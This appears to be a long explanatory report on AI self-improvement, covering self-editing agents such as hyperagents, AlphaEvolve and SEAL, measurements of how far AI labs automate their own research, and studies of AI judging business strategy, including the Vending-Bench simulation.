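The hyperagent also wrote itself a tool to track its scores and a memory to store its conclusions. In one entry, it recorded that a recent version had accepted 94% of the papers and that accuracy had dropped to 52%. It attributed this to an overcorrection in the previous round and then set stricter criteria for rejection. Such notes would be equally useful in a business, for example to record a failed price change.

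To test whether the editing skill was general, the researchers moved the editor to a third task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They kept the editor fixed and gave it 50 rounds to improve the task part. The original editor produced no improvement, while editors from the earlier runs produced graders with a typical score of 0.63. Moving only the editor gave nearly the same gain as moving the whole agent, so the skill was mostly in the editor.

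This is the best evidence so far that a program can get better at improving programs in general. But when the researchers let everything evolve for 200 rounds, the experienced hyperagent reached 0.64 and one that started from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that could be due to chance. The experience gave it a head start but did not clearly raise its final level. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. The models, tasks and scoring all stayed fixed.

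### AlphaEvolve at Google

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses a similar search to improve other programs. A person supplies a description of the problem, a working but usually simple program, and an evaluator, which is code that scores any proposed solution. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* describes the loop that follows. The system takes programs from a database and uses language models to modify them. It compiles and scores the results, then returns the best correct ones to the database. To keep the programs varied, it can evolve groups of them separately.

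Google Cloud reports that a scheduling method AlphaEvolve found recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel, a small routine that does heavy calculation, by 23% in the training of Google's Gemini models. This cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up only about 5% of that time and that speeding it up further could never save more than that.

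AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so this is a case of an AI system helping to make its successor. The feedback loop is weak, however, because a 1% saving makes the next Gemini slightly cheaper to train but does not by itself make that model better at finding further savings. People at Google also choose which routine to work on and when to train a new model.

Writing the evaluator can be the hardest part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that mathematicians and other experts working with AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints and finding scores that led the search to valid solutions.

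Google now sells AlphaEvolve to businesses. According to daily.dev's summary of a May 2026 Google DeepMind update, FM Logistic improved its routing efficiency by 10.4% using AlphaEvolve. This is a commercial result, but a computer can calculate the length of a delivery route without sending out a lorry, which it cannot do for the question of whether customers would pay for a new delivery service.

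### SEAL, a model that writes its own training data

Scaffold edits leave the model's weights alone. SEAL, short for Self-Adapting Language Models, changes them. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), a model reads a passage and writes what the researchers call a self-edit. This is a set of training examples based on the passage, sometimes with settings for the training, such as how large each change to the weights should be. The system then works as follows:

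1. The model proposes several self-edits.
2. The system retrains the model on each of them.
3. Each retrained version answers questions without seeing the passage.
4. The system rewards the self-edits that led to good answers, so that the model learns to write more like them.

A model that manages a shop could, in principle, turn a supplier's contract into questions and answers and train on them, so it would no longer need to look up the terms.

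The model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training directly on the passages, and 47.0% after training on SEAL's own examples. Examples written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, helped less. The model had learned to write material that suited its own training, a kind of self-improvement that editing a scaffold does not provide.

A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), points out that a self-edit could in principle be any code, including code that gathers new data or changes the scaffold. But in both studies the model could choose only the examples and settings, and a fixed procedure did the training. Repeating the method also takes a lot of computation, because each proposal needs its own round of training and testing.

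### A fast score chosen by people

Nearly all of these experiments depend on a score that a computer can produce quickly, and in all of them people chose the task and defined success. Even in the paper-review task, where experts often disagree, answers could be checked against past decisions. Google DeepMind (2025) describes AlphaEvolve as most helpful where progress "can be clearly and systematically measured", such as in mathematics and computer science.

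Some of the 2026 systems depend less on tests. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which an agent that reviews the work evolves together with the coding agent and gives it extra feedback, though the full Polyglot tests still follow. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) goes further with ELITE, which builds each new agent by reasoning about the code, without running the candidates on tasks or using their scores. This can work because a program's code is open to inspection, which is much less true of customers' reasons for buying.

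Zitong Yang, a computer scientist who wrote his doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, told Der Spiegel that "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems is verification" (Schlak, 2026, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*). If a system cannot tell whether its latest change was good, it may stall after the first round.

None of the systems described here used revenue or another market result as its score. For a rough estimate of what that would take, suppose a shop sells to 2% of its visitors, pays 50 cents in advertising for each visitor, and tests 80 versions of its agent, as many as the Darwin Gödel Machine produced. Raising the share of buyers to 5% would match the machine's proportional gain on SWE-bench. By the usual statistical standards, the shop would need about 600 visitors per version to detect a gain that large. Testing all 80 versions would cost $24,000 in advertising,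 close to the $22,000 for the machine's run, but with 200 visitors a day it would take eight months instead of two weeks.

Most single edits will have a much smaller effect. Detecting a rise from 2% to 2.5% requires 14,000 visitors, and if each edit had to be tested on that many, the search would cost $560,000 and take 15 years. An agent that edits itself while trying to earn real money has to accept feedback this slow, rely on a faster substitute such as clicks, or make most of its changes without knowing whether they helped.

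Test 1 is easier to pass. It requires the program's changes to improve its results on tasks that weren't used to select those changes. The fairest evidence comes from agents that improved themselves on one benchmark and then attempted another without further edits. Liu and colleagues tested both their own system and the Huxley-Gödel Machine this way, using two benchmarks related to SWE-bench but harder or broader.

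| System | Improved on | Then tested on | Starting agent | Improved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, run by Liu and colleagues | Polyglot | SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, run by Liu and colleagues | Polyglot | SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% |
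| Mendel Gödel Machine | Polyglot | SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Polyglot | SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 55.0% |

Programs therefore pass test 1 in coding, though the gains on new work are often much smaller than on the tasks that guided the search, and in one case the agent got worse. Hyperagents also pass it on new papers and a new robot task. None of these experiments tried the equivalent for a shop, which would be an agent that edits itself while selling one range of products and then earns more from a different range.

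## How much of their own development AI systems now do

In nearly all the self-editing experiments, the model's weights stayed fixed. AI companies develop the new models, and they now give much of that work to their existing ones. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all published measurements of this in 2026, but each measured something different, so a higher figure at one company does not mean that it has automated more.

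Anthropic and Google DeepMind use the term "recursive self-improvement" differently. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published by mid-June 2026, it means an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Anthropic wrote of this goal, "We are not there yet". Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, said in November 2026 that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in its progress. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes the approach as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors, which is a much weaker condition.

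### Who writes the code

The figure the companies report most often is the share of their code that AI writes. The table lists Anthropic's own figure, one for the whole of Google from The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*, and two for Google DeepMind from *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

| Company | Share | What it counts |
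|---|---|---|
| Google, 2026 | 75% | New code that AI generated and developers then reviewed |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines added to the company's main codebase that Claude wrote |
| Google DeepMind, September 2026 | 91.3% | Code changes that AI mainly wrote |
| Google DeepMind, September 2026 | 11.9% | Finished changes that took fewer than three rounds of human instruction |

The shares have risen quickly. Google's was 25% in October 2024, and Anthropic's was in the low single digits before February 2025.

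The two Google DeepMind figures are compatible because they measure different things. AI generated most of the code, but in about 88% of cases a person still had to set the direction, correct the work over several rounds or rewrite important parts. Even the 11.9% of cases that the company counts as fully autonomous can include two rounds of instruction.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic added eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 research staff in March, the median respondent estimated that AI had quadrupled their output. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR, a research group that tests AI systems, has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

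Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to the job, so the fixes made its service more reliable but did not save it four years of salary.

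### Research tasks that agents finish alone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, looks at whether agents finish the work that researchers give them. In October, agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

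These percentages cover only the tasks researchers chose to delegate, so they do not mean AI does 46% of OpenAI's research. The choice of tasks also changed between March and October, which matters because agents are much better at some tasks than others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model for its users.

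If researchers delegate equal numbers of these two kinds of task, the overall success rate is 52%. If they learn to delegate three checks for every coding task, it rises to 65.5%, even though the agents have not improved. OpenAI's data do not show how much of the rise from 23% to 46% happened this way.

A higher success rate can still save a lot of time, because a person has to check every result. Suppose a three-hour task needs half an hour of checking, and the person must start again if the agent fails. At 23% success, delegating saves an average of 0.19 hours per task. At 46%, it saves 0.88 hours, more than four times as much. If checking took an hour instead, delegating at 23% success would waste time.

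The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices, and the heaviest users reached $23,000. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff in exchange for three months of access to the best agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that people who use the agents find them valuable.

In interviews, researchers criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said people had come up with the ideas they discussed from the development of GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Such help contributes more directly to a new model than routine programming does, though The Rundown AI does not estimate how much it improved the result.

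### Good at reaching a goal, weaker at choosing one

Anthropic has tested its models on a small version of the research process. Each model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Similar speed-ups are unlikely in a real training run because the starting code left a lot of room for improvement, but the comparison between models is fair.

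A second experiment left more of the decisions to the agents. It tested whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Anthropic took the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers, and measured how much of it the researchers could close. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

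Anthropic also tested models' judgement on real work. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which acted as judge and could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

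The second result matters because an agent in charge would not know in advance when a researcher would take a wrong turn. At those rates, the agent's choices would beat the researcher's more than half the time only if the researcher took a wrong turn at more than two thirds of such moments. A model at this level is therefore more useful for giving researchers a second opinion than for replacing them.

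By August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. This figure weights each task by the time a person would need for it. Claude supplied some of the ratings, so the figure depends partly on its assessment of its own work.

### What TasteVal measures

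Researchers use the term "research taste" for the ability to choose good problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests experiment design and interpretation with eight new tasks, such as selecting training data or adapting an existing model. The AI system being tested describes an experiment in words. A second agent, the same in every run, writes the code, runs the experiment on one Nvidia H100 chip and reports the result. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours of chip time.

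The 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task. Jaffe and Sherburn took the best human attempt on each task as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 used chip time 2.3 times as efficiently. If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score, a model that efficient would match it in about 17.

The 2.3 is a geometric mean, and the results on individual tasks often differed by orders of magnitude. A model that was ten times as efficient as the expert on one task and half as efficient on another would average 2.2. The 95% interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model probably beat the experts, but by an uncertain margin. It also cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

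The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so newer models reach a given result much sooner. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

All eight tasks provide a fast and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of them, the efficiency of the older Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts it was compared with had been able to see their scores. But one would expect a drop, and a business agent would face the same difficulty when sales figures arrive late.

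The models were also worse than the experts at recognising when a result was due to luck. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. An agent that ran a shop this way might raise prices after one good week and treat the next good week as proof that it was right.

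None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so the result is little evidence of whether people are more original. Most of the experts' submissions, like most of those from the more efficient models, combined known methods.

TasteVal does not test how well models choose research problems. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer, because it has models judge which of two AI safety research proposals is better. On 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher.

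In November 2026, Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees. This is consistent with TasteVal, where the problem is fixed, another agent does the programming and a computer supplies the score. An employee has to produce work that colleagues can rely on, usually without a score to aim for. A company run by software would need this broader ability, because nobody would be there to notice a weak analysis.

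### Why more code need not mean faster progress

Suppose a research team needs ten days to test an idea: four to write the code, one to review it and five to run the experiment. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the whole test takes 6.4 days, so the team works about 1.6 times as fast as before. Even if the coding took no time, the test would still take six days, and the team would work less than 1.7 times as fast.

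Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. In the example, *p* is 0.4 and *s* is 10. The share that matters is the share of time, so AI could write all of a company's code and still leave most of the schedule unchanged.

Speeding up one step can also slow down another. If the AI produces so much code that review takes two days, the job takes 7.4 days and the speedup falls to 1.35 times. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck, and it now has Claude check every proposed change as well. In a test on past incidents, such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible.

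A team can avoid some of the waiting by preparing new ideas while an experiment runs. At OpenAI, more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of an average day. The number of chips then becomes the limit. If the team's computers can run only one five-day experiment at a time, it gets one result every five days, however many ideas its agents produce. The largest training runs take months, and as 凤凰网 points out, new chips and data centres can take years.

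Anthropic argues that progress could still be rapid, because most advances in AI come from many small improvements, which Claude is good at making, and because people who only set directions can each steer far more work. If so, people would do a smaller share of each project even if the model never learned to choose problems well. The company would still depend on their judgement and on having enough chips for the additional experiments.

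### Whether the laboratories are getting faster

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report on the model of that name, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved. This is what we would expect from the bottleneck example when only one step speeds up.

Both the report and Kavukcuoglu's remarks in November could be true, although they seem to conflict. AI may have contributed a lot to the new models while the overall rate of progress stayed the same, for instance because improvements had become harder to find and the company needed more help to keep up. He also spoke several weeks after the report, and the situation may have changed by then. The report is better evidence about speed because it assessed the whole process, whereas he was explaining the laboratory's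 success in an interview.

In an assessment published on November 5, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, gains that used to take a year would take a little over six months. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration.

This is stronger evidence than a count of lines or tasks, because it measures how good the resulting models are. But METR had no comparison group of researchers working without AI, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. Faster progress on clearly defined tasks also may not extend to work with vaguer goals.

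Google's and METR's findings together suggest that the effect differs between companies or depends on what is measured. It may not get easier to tell which. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update, warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. When METR tested Mythos Preview, it could say only that the model managed tasks of "at least" 16 hours, close to the limit of its existing tests.

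### The laboratory's next model and the shop's agent

All these measurements concern companies using AI to build new models, not deployed programs upgrading themselves. Other copies of Claude may have written most of the code for the next version, but an agent that uses Claude to run an online shop took no part in that work. Business agents today still improve mainly when an operator switches them to a newer model.

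If the AI company trained its next model on the shop's records, the shop would contribute to its own upgrade, but the AI company would decide which records to use and what the new model should be good at.

In a long trial of a business agent, the shop's accounts cannot show whether results improved because the agent changed itself or because a newer model replaced the old one. A fair test would be to run two copies of the shop on the same new model, one with the agent's accumulated edits and one with its original instructions and tools. Any lasting difference between them, beyond ordinary variation in sales, would be due to the agent's own changes.

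## Studies of AI judging strategy and finding business opportunities

A program that enters a new line of business has to think of something to sell, judge whether it is worth trying, and make it work. In the coding and research experiments, people had already chosen the goal, so those results are weak evidence that a program could choose a product. Business researchers have tested this kind of thinking more directly, mostly by giving language models and people the same task.

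### Product ideas and the people who might buy them

In 2021, 50 MBA students on a product design course proposed products that college students might buy for $50 or less. In May 2023, Karan Girotra, Christian Terwiesch and other researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the same assignment. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compares 200 of the students' ideas with 200 from GPT-4. The model wrote half of its ideas after seeing six successful ones from earlier courses. About 20 college-age Americans rated each idea on a scale from "definitely would not purchase" (0%) to "definitely would purchase" (100%).

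The students' ideas averaged 40.4% for purchase intent. GPT-4's averaged 46.4% without the examples and 49.3% with them, and 35 of the 40 best-rated ideas were GPT-4's. The ratings barely changed when the model rewrote the students' ideas in its own style, so its lead did not come from better wording. The percentages are not sales forecasts, because the raters spent no money. "Might or might not purchase" counted as 50%, and even the ideas that GPT-4 wrote with examples averaged slightly less than that.

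GPT-4's ideas also resembled each other more than the students' ideas did, which is a drawback for an agent that can make only a few attempts. Newer models produce more varied ideas, though still less varied than people's, and combining ideas from several companies' models makes the set almost as varied as people's. Generating 1,000 ideas instead of 100 covered more ground, but AI still had difficulty reaching some areas that the students had explored. In one particularly successful method, people supplied unmet needs and the AI proposed solutions. A business without people would have to find those needs another way, such as by reading customers' complaints.

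### Predicting which ventures will raise money

When ideas are easy to generate, choosing between them is the harder job. Early studies tested models as judges by measuring how far they agreed with experts, which is only useful if the experts are right. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) found a correlation of 0.52 between GPT-3.5's ratings of start-up strategies and those of expert judges. In 2025 Doshi and colleagues had groups of models compare business plans in pairs. According to a summary in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026), single answers were often inconsistent and biased, but the combined rankings resembled those of human experts.

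*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared predictions by AI models and people with actual fundraising results. It covered 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a website where the public pledges money for products not yet on sale. No model could have remembered the answers, because all the projects had started after the models' training ended and the researchers published the predictions before the results were known. The models and the human forecasters read the same 500-word summaries. The models and 346 managers judged which project in each pair would raise more, while three MBA-trained investors each ranked the whole list.

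| Forecaster | Rank correlation with the result | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers' combined ranking | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest of the three investors | 0.04 | 52% |

A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect order, and 0 means one no better than guessing. With only 30 projects, Gemini's lead over the best investor narrowly missed statistical significance, but its lead over the managers was clear. Anthropic's Claude models ranked near the bottom of those tested, even though they are leading models.

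Combining human and model forecasts did not beat the best model alone. This weakens the case for the supervised firm, at least for this kind of decision, because a person who overrules a model that forecasts better makes the firm's choices worse.

The pledges were real money, which makes this better evidence than stated purchase intent. But backers pledge before anyone has to manufacture the product at a profit. The models were also choosing among 30 projects that people had already designed and publicly launched.

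Some of what models know about start-ups would not help a program choose its own business. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tested how well nine models could predict success from 9,000 anonymised profiles of company founders. DeepSeek-V3's picks were right a little over 11% of the time, more than six times the 1.9% baseline, though most would still fail. This skill would not apply to a company without a founder, because there would be no such profile to assess.

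### Choosing a strategy and sticking to it

After choosing a venture, a company must repeatedly decide how to divide money between its present business and a possible new one. Allen and McDonald tested this kind of decision with Back Bay Battery, a teaching simulation in which a company spends its research budget over eight periods. At the start, an established battery technology brings in about 80% of the company's revenue and a newer one brings in the rest. The score combines total profit, total revenue and the newer technology's revenue at the end.

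The researchers tested 34 models, disguised the names in the simulation so the models would not recognise it, and compared the results with those of 249 MBA students. Several small models from late 2024 and early 2025, led by OpenAI's o3-mini, beat the students' average. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, which came out later and did better on most other benchmarks, scored below it. They made high profits from the old technology but invested too little in the new one to score well.

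Part of that decline depends on how the score weighs profit against growth, and an owner who wanted cash within eight periods might have preferred the newer models' results. But favoring the existing business is a handicap for a program that is supposed to find new ones, and in this case models with better general ability still did it.

Models can also have fixed preferences when they give advice. *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return* (Romasanta, Thomas and Levina, 2026) describes an experiment in which seven models chose between pairs of opposite strategies, 50 times for each pair. The models nearly always recommended long-term over short-term results, and a distinctive product over a cheap standard one, even though Walmart and Costco have built very large businesses on low prices.

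The researchers then varied the question in thousands more trials with ChatGPT. No change in the wording shifted the answers by as much as 2% on the choice between a distinctive and a cheap product. Reversing the order of the two options made the favoured answer 19% less likely on five other choices. Describing the company shifted the answers by only 11% on average.

Romasanta and colleagues did not establish which strategy was right for each company, so a strong preference was not necessarily a mistake. But test 2 requires a program to change its business model in response to evidence, and a program that reacts more to the order of the options than to the facts about the company is poorly suited to doing so. Its advice may also not predict what it would do. ChatGPT tended to recommend exploring new markets over improving the existing business, whereas GPT-5 favored improving the existing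 business when it had a simulated budget to spend.

### When real owners take the advice

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a business adviser that ran on GPT-4 raised the revenue and profits of small-business owners in Kenya. The researchers randomly assigned half of 640 owners to have access to the adviser between May and November 2023. The owners sold food, farmed or washed cars, among other trades, and those with access wrote to the adviser on WhatsApp, according to *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

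On average, the AI adviser made no detectable difference to business performance. But the later journal version reports that owners whose businesses were already weak did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while stronger ones may have gained more than 15%. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, and the difference seems to come from which suggestions they carried out. A program that runs a business alone has to choose among suggestions itself, and producing more of them will not help if it cannot tell good ones from bad.

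A more recent trial, reported in *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), found larger gains for firms that know how to use AI. All 515 fast-growing start-ups in the trial got access to leading models. A randomly chosen group also received case studies of how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended general workshops on entrepreneurship. The firms that received case studies found 44% more uses for AI, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and had 1.9 times the revenue.

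Both groups had the same models, so the difference measures the value of knowing where to use AI. The difference was largest among the most successful tenth of firms, so a typical start-up probably gained much less than the average. One start-up went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week programme with an automated system for preparing bids, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*. Its founders still ran the company, so the trial is good evidence that AI makes firms run by people more competitive. An autonomous business would have to compete with such firms.

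### Good ideas that work badly

In the purchase-intent study, nobody had to make the products. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested what happens when people carry ideas out, using ideas for research on language models. The study randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea written by either an expert or an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher spent about 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from then scored the results from 1 to 10.

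| Average score | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on paper but lost their lead when people tried them, because their scores fell significantly further. The human ideas finished ahead, but their lead was not significant when the researchers counted each project once. The experiment therefore shows that the first impression was misleading, but not that the AI ideas were worse in the end.

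Some of this should carry over to business. A product description can leave out the supplier's minimum order, the cost of returns or the price of advertising, just as a research proposal can leave out a difficulty that appears only in the experiment. But the size of the gap in this study is a poor estimate for a shop, for two reasons. Si and colleagues did not let the researchers change the main method, whereas a founder can change the product or the price if the first version fails. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also an old model now. Researchers could measure the gap in business by randomly assigning AI and human business ideas to founders and comparing the sales.

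When ratings only weakly predict how well ideas perform, having more ideas to choose from also helps less. Suppose ratings and results both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.2 between them. The best-rated of 10 ideas will then perform about 0.3 standard deviations above average, and the best-rated of 1,000 about 0.65. If the agent had only 10 ideas, doubling the correlation to 0.4 would help nearly as much as increasing the number of ideas to 1,000.

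### Whether a model trained on the past can find something new

Felin and Holweg argue in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024) that more data and better predictions will not close this gap. A language model learns which words tend to go together in existing text, so its answers lean towards what most people have written. A valuable new venture often rests on a belief that most people reject, since otherwise someone would probably have started it already. The evidence for such a belief may not exist until someone acts on it.

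Felin and Holweg's main example is powered flight. When the Wright brothers began, much of the evidence suggested that heavier-than-air machines would not work. The brothers had a theory of what was missing and ran experiments to produce new data. Felin and Holweg call this mismatch between belief and existing evidence a "data-belief asymmetry" and regard it as the source of real novelty.

Felin extended the case in *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), a published debate between strategy researchers. He argued that a language model trained on the scientific texts of 1633 would have called Galileo's view of the solar system wrong. He also cited the Ranke-4B models, which were trained only on text from before 1913 or a later cut-off date and repeat the dominant beliefs of their time. These models are very small, so they are weak evidence about what the largest models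 can do.

In a study of venture capital that Felin cites, investors who adopted machine learning tools got better at picking companies that resembled past successes but were less likely to back the unusual ones that became rare, very large successes. The Kickstarter result fits this pattern, because past taste should be a good guide to what thousands of ordinary backers will like.

The objection matters less if the program only needs to cover its costs. Test 3 requires it to earn money in a line of business that nobody chose for it, and selling a slightly better phone stand would count. Such a business does not depend on a belief that most people reject. Felin and Holweg's argument applies to the more ambitious hope that software will open up entirely new industries.

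In the same debate, Felipe Csaszar replied that people, too, learn only from the past, and that a computer can make up for weak judgement by searching far more possibilities. Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School argued that most innovation recombines existing knowledge, and that the Wright brothers built on 30 years of earlier research.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve used the kind of large-scale search that Csaszar describes to find new, more efficient methods of multiplying matrices, or grids of numbers. Si and colleagues list these methods among the achievements of systems built on language models. A system that could only restate accepted views could not have found them. Felin and Holweg could still call the methods recombinations of known ideas, but that would mean recombination can produce something new and useful.

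A computer can check a mathematical result by itself, however. To find out whether people in Leeds will pay $30 for a folding bicycle basket, someone has to offer it to them. Csaszar concedes much of this when he says AI strategy depends on finding tests that show clearly whether a decision was good.

An agent with a browser and a bank account can run such experiments, unlike a model that only produces text. It can put up a web page for a product that most people think is pointless and see who orders it. In Felin and Holweg's view, human theories make directed experiments like this possible. An agent can in principle run them too, so the dispute is over whether it picks experiments worth paying for.

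Competition makes that harder because an opportunity shrinks as more firms take it up. If a hundred agents run on the same model and see the same sales data, many may decide to sell the same bicycle basket, and the last to do so will find the customers already taken.

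## Simulated companies run by AI

A firm's earlier decisions limit its later ones. If it buys too much stock in March, it will be short of cash in April. Most studies of AI and strategy have tested one decision at a time, so several research groups have built simulated companies in which an AI agent makes hundreds or thousands of connected decisions. Mistakes in a simulation cost no real money, and researchers can compare models by having each one run the same company in the same market.

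### A vending machine for a year

The best-known of these simulations is *Vending-Bench 2* by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, including in real shops. An agent gets $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco. It searches the internet for wholesalers, orders from them by email, moves the goods from a storeroom to the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The location costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Otherwise, its score is the money in its account after a year, and unsold stock doesn't count.

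Some suppliers are dishonest and quote absurd prices or deliver something other than what they offered. Even honest suppliers charge as much as they can get. Deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so the agent also has to keep good notes.

The best average score has tripled in about a year. Futurism reported just under $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The highest score so far, for Gemini 4 Carbon, comes from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The last column compares each score with the $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a good strategy could earn.

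| Model | Average final balance | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 26% |

Andon Labs based its $63,000 estimate on the most profitable product that models had found in early runs. It assumed that a good player could bargain the wholesale price down by half and would need 60 days of sales data to work out how best to stock the machine. This gave about $206 a day for the rest of the year. Epoch AI describes the $63,000 as what a strong human strategy could reach, but the figure was calculated and does not come from a person playing through the simulated year. It would be lower if suppliers refused to halve their prices.

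The score leaves out the cost of running the model. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a simulated year costs $810 with GPT-6 Astra but only $104 with the smaller GPT-6 Sol, whose score averaged $14,428. After subtracting that cost and the starting $500, Astra made $14,205 and Sol $13,824. Even Astra's running cost was only about 5% of what its machine earned. Running an agent is therefore affordable in this simulation, though it would take a larger share of a less profitable business's earnings.

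Newer models do not always do better. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than its predecessor Opus 5, which averaged $11,182. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because each average comes from only five or six runs. For instance, Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over GPT-6 Astra is smaller than the $1,074 margin Andon Labs gives for Astra's score.

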